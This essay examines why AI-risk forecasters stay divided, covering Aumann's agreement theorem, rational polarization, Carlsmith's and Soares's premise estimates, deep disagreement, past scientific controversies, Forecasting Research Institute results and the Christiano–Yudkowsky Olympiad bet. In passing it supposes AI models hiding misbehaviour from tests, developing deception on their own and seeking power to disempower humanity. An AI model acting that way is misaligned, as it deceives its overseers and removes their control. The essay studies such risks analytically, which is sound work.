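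Evidence may change people's minds more than their forecasts suggest, because people who try to imagine the same event can picture very different things. If asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may think of one that defies powerful governments, while a skeptic may think of one that only technically meets the question's criteria. They might react the same way to the same real incident. The project also asked about only one event at a time, and a skeptic who would dismiss any single warning sign might respond strongly to three in a row.

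Another possibility is to wait until 2030 and trust whichever side has forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions from 2022 that had answers by mid-2025, so neither side is ahead yet. Even a side that forecasts AI correctly up to 2030 could be wrong about 2100.

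The hopeful reading is therefore about half right. The four disagreements are about matters of fact, and most of the answers are a long way off, but both sides may not accept those answers when they come. A better test would be to ask both groups how likely a catastrophe is if AI becomes the main force in the world in 2045. The dispute would be about timing after all if their estimates converged. If the estimates stayed as far apart as they were for 2070, the two sides would have to explain why one sees the same future as deadly and the other as manageable.

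## Why the same evidence need not produce agreement

The skeptics and worried forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project exchanged estimates and reasons for eight weeks but finished almost as far apart as they began. A well-known theorem implies that rational people who meet certain conditions cannot remain divided in this way, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. Which one failed matters because some failures would also prevent future evidence from bringing the two sides together.

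### Aumann's theorem

A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen completely different evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know both posteriors, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

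Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin that may be weighted. Two people consider every possible weighting equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they share these figures, each can work out the other's result, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, agreement takes longer, because a figure of 2/3 could come from one head or from three heads and a tail. But if they keep revising and announcing their figures, they will eventually agree.

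The proof starts with the set of possibilities that the two people commonly know to contain the truth. The first person's information divides this set into pieces, and their posterior for the event must be the same in every piece, or it would not be common knowledge. That posterior is therefore also the event's probability across the whole set. The same is true of the second person's posterior. With a common prior, the event has only one probability across the whole set, so the two posteriors are equal.

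### Which condition fails

Estimates of AI risk are public. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) prints several side by side, including around 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 to 25 percent from Amodei. Publishing these estimates does not quite make them common knowledge in Aumann's sense, but that probably isn't the main obstacle to agreement. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that people with the same prior cannot disagree substantially even when they have only a weakened form of common knowledge.

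Lack of trust is a more likely explanation. In the coin example, each person treats the other's figure as an accurate summary of tosses they did not see. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", which gives others little reason to move towards that person's estimate. Aumann also pointed out that people can respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may disregard unpleasant information, and each side in the AI debate often thinks the other is doing this.

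People may also have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other do "disagree heartily". In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks how anyone could justify favouring their own prior when, for all they know, it was switched with somebody else's at birth.

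That is a good reason to be humble about a prior, but it does not give the two sides a shared prior. For a coin, a natural prior treats every weighting as equally likely, but no prior is equally natural for the chance that a new kind of mind will destroy its makers.

### How one test result can push two people apart

Suppose an AI model misbehaves in a test and the testers catch it. A worried person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent takes this as evidence of danger, while a skeptic who puts it at 1 percent takes it as evidence that testing works.

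To update a probability, each person converts it to odds and multiplies by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't:

| | Worried person | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe before the test | 20% | 1% |
| The same chance as odds | 1 to 4 | 1 to 99 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 1/2 |
| Odds after the test | 1 to 2 | 1 to 198 |
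| Chance of catastrophe after the test | 33% | 0.5% |

Both calculated correctly, but the worried person's estimate went from 20 times the skeptic's before the test to about 66 times the skeptic's after it.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) explains how two careful people can assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence. In its example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player because she thinks he is playing white, while Bob concludes that Jones is stronger because he thinks Jones is playing white. If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, and people agree on how, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if the meaning of the evidence also depends on something else,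 such as who is playing white.

In the AI example, the other factor could be how much misbehaviour tests miss. Suppose both people accept these chances that a test will catch a model misbehaving:

| | If a catastrophe is coming | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tests miss most misbehaviour | 70% | 20% |
| Tests catch most misbehaviour | 20% | 70% |

The thinking behind the table is that if tests miss most misbehaviour, a catch suggests there is much more they missed. But if tests catch most misbehaviour, regular catches suggest the safety system is working, and it would be more worrying if the catches stopped.

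The worried person is 80 percent sure that tests miss most misbehaviour. They put the chance of a catch at 60 percent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20) if a catastrophe is coming and 30 percent (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70) if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. The skeptic is 80 percent sure that tests catch most misbehaviour, which swaps the 60 and the 30 and gives a ratio of one half.

In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that had ended safely. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents became more certain that it isn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have considered breakdowns inevitable but easy to contain, while the opponents considered every breakdown dangerous. They present this only as a possibility, and conclude that the result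 does not prove anyone was irrational. When they ran their models with random probabilities, beliefs moved apart in 5 to 12 percent of trials, so the effect is uncommon but not extremely rare.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that this defence does not cover people who can predict which way evidence will shift their opinions. In the example, a test that caught nothing would have lowered the worried person's estimate to 12.5 percent and raised the skeptic's to 1.7 percent. Someone who would be more worried by either result, assuming after a clean one that the model must be hiding something, is not reasoning consistently, and neither is a skeptic who would find both results reassuring.

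### Why more tests may not help

Even a lot of shared evidence may not bring the two people to agree. Standard results in probability theory show that people who see the same informative signals for long enough will end up agreeing, if neither ruled out the truth at the start. But these results assume that people know how the signals relate to the question.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, dropped this assumption. They proved that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about how to read the signals can leave two people with substantially different beliefs forever. Each can be almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other won't. Not every kind of uncertainty has this effect. In one standard case, whether it does depends on how much probability people assign to very surprising results.

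Their example of such a surprise comes from a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence of a programme, and residue at three sites would probably convince everyone. If inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, people would start to suspect the measuring equipment rather than conclude that every building contained a nuclear facility.

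The AI example shows how disagreement can last. Suppose the two people see thousands of tests, and testers catch a model misbehaving in 70 percent of them. According to the table, this could mean either that a catastrophe is coming and tests miss most misbehaviour, or that no catastrophe is coming and tests catch most of it. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish these possibilities, so each person keeps the relative weights they started with. The worried person initially gave each possibility 16 percent and ends up at 50 percent for a catastrophe. The skeptic initially gave them 0.2 and 79.2 percent and ends up at about 0.25 percent.

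By then they would agree almost perfectly about the results of the next thousand tests. This may be why superforecasters and experts can be about equally accurate on short-range questions about AI and still disagree about catastrophe.

If testers had caught misbehaviour in only 20 percent of the tests, the two people's estimates would have moved closer together, to about 6 percent for the worried person and about 4 for the skeptic. Studying the tests themselves would also help, for instance by planting known faults in models and counting how many the testers find. If both people learned how much the tests miss, they would interpret every later detection of misbehaviour in the same way.

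### Which past cases resemble advanced AI

The two people in the example started at 20 percent and 1 percent. Real people's starting points may differ partly because they have different standards for judging an unprecedented event. For example, people differ in how much they rely on the outside view and how much on the inside view, which means reasoning from a case's own details.

Anyone who takes the outside view has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare AI with. Suppose one person compares advanced AI with 20 earlier technologies that people feared and that did not end in catastrophe. The rule from Aumann's coin example, which adds one to the number of bad outcomes and two to the number of cases, gives a 1/22 chance of catastrophe, or about 5 percent. Another person compares AI with the arrival of a much more intelligent species. Their only case is the arrival of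 humans, which they consider a disaster for other species, so the same rule gives a 2/3 chance.

To choose between these classes, people have to decide which features of AI matter. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith considers the argument that chimpanzees should have been wary of creating humans, because humans now control their fate. He finds it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape AI. But he also thinks AI differs from earlier technologies. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, as a power-seeking AI might.

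The choice of reference class therefore depends largely on P2, the claim that AI will pursue aims of its own. People who reject P2 will compare AI with other technologies, while people who accept it will look for cases involving rival agents, so the outside view cannot settle their dispute about P2. The historical record is also biased in one respect, because nobody would be alive to record human extinction.

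Two people who both worry about AI risk can still draw on different precedents. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, expected governments to fail to act on any warning from a smaller AI disaster. He called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicted that it would not lead to a worldwide ban on risky virus research. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that helped turn countries against nuclear power.

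People also disagree about how far to discount their own reasoning. Carlsmith tried to allow for his sense that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and for the fact that most people he discusses the subject with share his concern. The blogger Liam Robins worked through 11 claims to reach an estimate of 2.76 percent in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). He later raised it to 17.42 percent, mainly because he decided he had discounted his inside view too heavily, and less because of events in the meantime.

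### Long chains of reasoning

In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares assigned his own probabilities to its six premises, admitting that he chose them quickly. Each figure assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise, for the years up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
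| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 95% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith was unsure of his numbers. Trying low and high values for the premises gave him results from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, he said his estimate had risen above 10 percent.

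Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. He argues that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they give each step something near 50 percent. Three such steps multiply to 12.5 percent and six to about 1.6 percent, whatever the subject. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and gave him very little chance.

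The usual defence of multiplying the probabilities is that each one assumes the earlier steps have happened, but that is hard to imagine properly. If Trump won the first stage, he was probably a better campaigner than people had thought, which made him more likely to win every later stage. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a candidate is unusually good, and that a good candidate wins each of six stages 90 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent of the time. Beforehand, the candidate has a 50 percent chance of winning any given stage. Multiplying six of those chances gives 1.6 percent, but the actual chance of winning all six is about 27 percent.

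Soares also showed that the same method can make survival look unlikely. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a competent research culture, someone who cautiously gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent would put the chance of survival at only 22.5 percent. Soares did not endorse these figures but used them to show that the result depends on which outcome is assumed to require a series of steps.

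Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. In his view, some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thought the AI argument had at least two or three separate steps, since AI has to arrive and then people have to fail to control it. But he accepted that he might have underestimated the connection between $1 trillion of damage and complete disempowerment.

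Soares's warning about the method is sound, but it explains only part of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. If Carlsmith used Soares's figures for just the third and fifth premises, his result would rise from 5 to 27 percent. Those premises are about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain the damage, and they disagree about both regardless of how many steps the argument is divided into.

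### Who has to prove what

Each side also tends to place the burden of proof on the other. Thorstad places it on people who predict a catastrophe. He grants that power is useful for many goals, but he doesn't think it follows that AI would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

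Thorstad thinks people worried about AI must show more than some degree of misalignment, since a system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. They have to show that AI would pursue power even if humans permanently lost control as a result, and he thinks such a strong claim needs an equally strong argument. He notes that many examples of AI learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests.

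Carlsmith starts from the decision to build, and thinks that people should approach creating agents much more intelligent than themselves with "extreme caution". This suggests that builders have to show that AI is safe, just as engineers have to show that a bridge will stand before anyone drives over it, without waiting for critics to prove that it will fall. Cappelen and colleagues similarly want skeptics to explain how humanity would survive.

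Both rules for assigning the burden of proof are familiar, which is probably why each side thinks its own is obvious. Scientists expect strong evidence from whoever makes a surprising claim, and regulators expect it from whoever wants to sell a new drug. If the true chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, nobody can show either that AI will destroy humanity or that it won't, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses the argument.

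The two rules do not necessarily conflict, because Thorstad's is about what to believe and Carlsmith's is about what to do. Someone could consider the case for expecting a catastrophe unproven and still want companies to wait. However, waiting also does harm, such as delaying cures for diseases, and a skeptic can ask worried people to show that the danger justifies the delay.

### Is this a deep disagreement?

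If the two sides differ about what counts as a good reason, perhaps no argument could bring them to agree. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (2005, first published 1985) held that people can argue only when they share a background of beliefs, preferences and ways of settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can settle the question with the record book because both trust it.

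In a deep disagreement, people's background commitments clash. Two people can agree about when a fetus's heart starts to beat and still disagree about abortion, because one believes an immortal soul enters the egg shortly after conception. Such disagreements remain after both sides have answered every ordinary criticism, and appeals to fact don't affect them. Fogelin concluded that argument cannot resolve them and only persuasion is left. He did not count every heated or stubborn dispute as deep, since sometimes one person is simply being pig-headed.

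His critics are more hopeful. Lugg's early reply (1986) is titled *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic: No Cause for Alarm*. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that people can resolve deep disagreements rationally, for instance if both sides suspend judgment. Henderson (2020) also discusses this proposal. Suspending judgment would be of limited use with AI, because companies and governments would still have to decide what to do.

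Wright distinguishes Fogelin's modest claim that argument cannot settle some disputes from Fogelin's more radical claim that no rational means can settle them. The difference matters for AI risk because events might settle a dispute about it even if argument cannot. Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how people could tell that their disagreement is deep. They could hardly find out without arguing first, so the possibility that it is deep is a poor reason to stop arguing early.

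The dispute over AI meets part of Fogelin's test. Ordinary criticism did not end it in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, and the organisers traced some of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. *What are Deep Disagreements?* (Arroyo, 2024) identifies two models of deep disagreement in Fogelin's article, and the project's result fits the one in which whole systems of belief clash, rather than single ultimate beliefs. Andreessen's complaint that the arguments contain nothing testable also looks like a disagreement over what counts as evidence.

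But new facts could still change minds in this dispute. Skeptics in the project named test results that would make them much more worried. Carlsmith wrote that he would feel "a *lot* less worried" if he learned that one of his premises was false, and Soares would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070. By contrast, it is hard to think of a biological discovery that would move either side of the abortion debate as much.

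Fogelin notes that it makes sense to call people biased only if they are ignoring reasons they would accept in other circumstances. So when skeptics and worried people accuse each other of motivated reasoning, as described in earlier sections, they are assuming that they share standards.

Most of the dispute is therefore ordinary, but parts of it may be deep. Fogelin allows for such a mix, since he thinks arguing becomes harder by degrees as people have less common ground. The clearest candidates for deep disagreement are the choice of reference class and the burden of proof. Facts can change the minds of people who already agree on a reference class, but they do not show which class is right, and no experiment can determine who should have to prove their case.

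### How far to move towards an opponent

Philosophers disagree about how people should respond when a peer, meaning someone equally intelligent and well informed, reaches a different conclusion. Adam Elga recommends giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the final medians were 20 percent for the worried group and 0.12 percent for the skeptics, so equal weighting would give about 10 percent by a simple average or 1.7 percent by averaging the odds geometrically. But Elga adds that when a dispute is connected to many others, people may reasonably not consider their opponents peers, so a worried person who thinks skeptics are also wrong about alignment and the speed of progress might not have to change their estimate much. David Christensen also thinks people should change their views a good deal, and he warns them not to use the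 disputed reasoning to decide that the other person is unreliable. He would tell both groups to judge each other by their records on other questions, which would give them less reason to keep their original estimates. Thomas Kelly thinks the original evidence still counts alongside the peer's opinion, so whoever assessed it better should change their view less. His advice to go back to the arguments is sensible, but it does little to end a dispute in which both groups think they assessed the evidence better.

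Carlsmith faced a version of this problem when he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than he took the median view there to be. He knew that working among people who disagreed with him could distort his judgment, and he planned to stay in touch with people who held other views. But he would not rule out in advance learning something that would move his views closer to those of his new colleagues, because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions.

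## How long expert disputes end, and whether new evidence is ending this one

Experts sometimes reach agreement after decades of argument, even when they began with different ideas of what counts as evidence. In *Scientific controversies*, Engelhardt and Caplan (1987) brought together scholars from the sciences and humanities to explain how such disputes end. Their four main examples were whether the supposed cancer drug Laetrile worked, whether homosexuality was a disease, how safe workplaces should be, and whether nuclear power was useful. In these cases people argued about ethics, money and politics as well as facts, as they do over AI.

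### Resolution, closure and abandonment

The philosopher Ernan McMullin, who wrote one of the book's chapters, distinguished three endings:

- Resolution: the participants come to agree because the evidence and arguments favour one answer.
- Closure: an authority or a procedure, such as a vote, ends the dispute whether or not the evidence has settled it.
- Abandonment: people stop arguing because they lose interest, run out of money or die.

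In 1866 the Linguistic Society of Paris stopped accepting papers on the origin of language. Its authority closed the dispute without answering the question, so linguists took it up again in the twentieth century. A vote can also close a dispute. In 1973 the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association decided to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder. Opponents forced a referendum, and 58 percent of the members who voted supported the trustees. The trustees had good evidence, but it was the vote that ended the official dispute.

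Another contributor to *Scientific Controversies*, Tom Beauchamp, uses "closure" more broadly, for any end to a controversy. He points out that closure in this sense is an outcome, not a process, so people still have to ask what brought it about. The cause affects whether objections recur, because only resolution gives the losing side a reason to drop its objection.

### Continental drift and salt

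In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to coastlines that fit together and to matching fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea for the next half century, largely because nobody knew of a force that could push a continent through solid ocean floor.

In 1963 the geologists Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews suggested that if new sea floor forms along mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should carry matching magnetic stripes on either side of each ridge. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and molten rock records the field's direction as it hardens, so each reversal should leave a pair of stripes. By 1966 surveys had found stripes that matched almost perfectly, and their widths fitted the dates of reversals in rocks on land. Most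 geologists accepted continental drift within a few years because the stripes were so hard to explain in any other way. The old objection that nobody had explained what moved the continents lost its force, although it still had no complete answer.

Doctors agree that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, but they have argued for decades over whether persuading whole populations to eat less would prevent heart disease and early deaths. Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016) examined 269 reports on the question from the late 1970s to 2014. They classed 54 percent as supporting the idea, 33 percent as contradicting it and 13 percent as inconclusive. Each report was about one and a half times as likely to cite a report that agreed with it as one that didn't. A decisive study would have to control what thousands of people eat for years, which is very hard, so researchers rely on indirect studies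 that their opponents can always fault.

Geologists settled their dispute over continental drift by collecting more data than the doctors and by finding a result, the magnetic stripes on the seafloor, that one theory had predicted and its rivals could not easily explain. People have collected a great deal of data about AI since 2022, but it can resolve the dispute over risk only if it includes a result that one side predicted and the other cannot easily explain.

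### Why more research can leave a dispute open

Experts may not agree on whether a test worked. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, or ripples in space, using large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Whether their results refuted his depended on who had the better detector. The obvious way to judge a detector was to see whether it found waves, but that required knowing whether there were any to find. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circular problem the experimenters' regress. Weber's critics tried to get around it by feeding artificial pulses into the detectors, and theirs picked up the pulses better than his. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape. Physicists had mostly rejected his claim by the mid-1970s, though Collins and the historian of physics Allan Franklin later disagreed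 about whether the evidence alone had justified this.

Tests for hidden misbehaviour in AI can lead people into the same circle. When a test finds nothing, either the model is safe or the test is bad, and people who already expect the model to be safe will trust the test more. Engineers can deliberately train a model to deceive and see whether the testers catch it, much as Weber's critics used artificial pulses. But just as Weber argued that real signals might differ from those pulses, a critic can argue that deception an AI develops by itself may look different from deception it was trained to produce.

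Research can also supply both sides with facts. Science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued this in "How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse" (2004). He thought nature was complex enough for different sciences to produce sound findings that support different political aims. An ecologist and a molecular biologist can both do good work on genetically modified crops and leave a reader with opposite impressions of the danger. Sarewitz recommended that people settle their dispute over values openly, through politics, before asking scientists for help.

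People who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up can both accurately quote the same panel. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and surveys its AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Those who want to slow AI down can quote the survey in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asked about catastrophes in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Those who want to speed it up can quote the next survey, on AI's benefits, in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million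 people in 2050 if progress is slow, but only 500,000 if it is rapid.

A third obstacle is how experts learn. Jeryl Mumpower and Thomas Stewart argued in 1996 that competent, honest and disinterested experts can keep disagreeing because they learned to judge from different feedback. Superforecasters earn their reputations on questions about the next year or two, where expecting little change is often wise. Machine learning researchers watch AI systems beat one test after another. Each group learns a habit that works in its own field, and neither has had any feedback about human extinction.

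A forecasting experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 shows that feedback can improve experts' predictions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. One of Steinhardt's students, Alexander Wei, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30 percent on MATH by July 2025, and thought everybody else was too optimistic. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that in July 2025 he announced that an OpenAI model built by a team he led had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students.

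### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers a larger test. From June to October of that year, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about risks to humanity and related trends. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four were about AI results that turned out much better than most participants had expected, and the table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened:

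| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results are not independent, since AI systems improved faster than either group expected on everything at once. For someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022, the averages favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1 if the four results count as a single surprise. Treating the results as independent and multiplying the four ratios of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' would give the experts too much credit, at about 65 to 1.

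The experts also tended to expect more change on subjects where little happened. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts' larger errors on such questions help explain why they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. The climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, so these results don't show that any one person expected too much of technology in general.

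Individual participants easily beat educated members of the public but did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly.

### Why the missing correlation matters most

The institute also found no statistically significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero.

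The forecasters who were accurate on near-term questions were neither mostly worried about AI nor mostly calm, and this matters more to the dispute than the fact that almost everyone underestimated AI. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the best available guide to whose forecast to trust would be a record of getting nearer questions right. If the accurate forecasters had leaned either way, a neutral person would have had a reason to move toward their view. Since they didn't, that person still doesn't know whose estimate of the danger to believe. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk get slow feedback and have few good stand-ins for the long-run outcome.

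Part of the explanation is probably that the two sides expected similar things to happen in the near term. A reader's comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the institute's finding that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. If a worried person and a skeptic both give an event a 30 percent chance, the outcome can't show which of them is the better forecaster. Geologists who believed in continental drift and those who didn't had different expectations about the magnetic stripes on the seafloor, but these forecasters mostly agreed about what would happen soon.

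The missing correlation is only weak evidence that no link exists. There were just 38 questions, the participants' scores were close together, and some questions covered subjects as far from AI as the price of hydrogen. People who expect no change also score well every year until something drastic happens, so this kind of record may favour them even if disaster is coming. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030, when the institute can look for a link again.

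The tournament's long-run estimates may also have been unreliable. When the organisers asked members of the public to estimate extinction risk as odds instead of percentages, the answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the participants' failure to persuade one another. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face less risk of being embarrassingly wrong. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how many others shared those forecasts. But the timing also fits the believers' own account, in which AI becomes dangerous only after it becomes much more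 capable. Participants had simpler complaints. One later doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated topics, and another recalled that feedback came so late that they had only their own notes to rely on.

### How the expert panel has moved

The institute's monthly panel can show whether people change their minds as evidence comes in. In the summer of 2025 it asked members to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver. A technology of the decade, such as credit cards, scores 7, a technology of the century, such as electricity, scores 8, agriculture scores 9 and the rise of humans scores 10. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026 and compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times:

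| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The gap between the groups halved in nine months, mainly because the superforecasters moved towards the experts. The public barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Behind these averages, 15 percent of the members raised their forecast by more than a point and 11 percent lowered theirs by as much. But the level that superforecasters most often considered likeliest rose from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026.

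The two groups also gave similar forecasts for AGI under the panel's demanding definition. Both put the chance of it before 2100 at 80 percent. If it comes by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On the same condition, the median expert gives a one in four chance that it comes by 2039.

AI is still advancing faster than panel members expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported in its survey of late 2025 that AI had outpaced most members' near-term forecasts on coding and other tests. In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The baseline was an hour and a half, and the median forecasts for December were between three and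 four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

Evidence seems to be settling the first half of P1, as it did the dispute over continental drift. Superforecasters and experts are converging on the view that AI will be very powerful, and they can say why. But a person can score high on Silver's scale without being worried. In the same survey, 70 percent of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts.

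The survey on risk, a month later, shows where disagreement remains. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether such events would frighten governments into acting before anything worse happened. This is a question about P3, and AI's scores on mathematics tests don't resolve it.

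### A bet on the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to settle part of their disagreement by making predictions. In November 2021 they argued about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave gold an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

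He calculated beforehand how much the result should shift trust between the two forecasters. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given that outcome twice the probability Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If AI failed, Christiano would have given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, so the same person could trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. He later moved this arithmetic to a footnote because neither of them had thought about the question long enough to justify such a large change.

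Christiano also said that a gold medal for an AI might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky expected from 30 to 50 percent. If no AI won, he would only have needed to lower the 25 percent to about 23.7 percent to be consistent, since he already thought that result was likely. Stating these numbers in advance made it much harder for him to decide afterwards that the medal had never mattered.

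In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Both solved only the first five of the six problems. Christiano confirmed that he had lost, and the prediction site where thousands of people had bet on the same question settled it as a yes.

Even such a concrete question needed many rules. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued over whether an AI could qualify by solving the previous year's problems. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a long list of conditions there, including that the system had to exist before the contest and that its makers could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. Reviewing his own forecasting, he thought he had overestimated the difficulty of problems in a field he knew well, but he attributed his surprise mainly to AI's progress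 in mathematics, which had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

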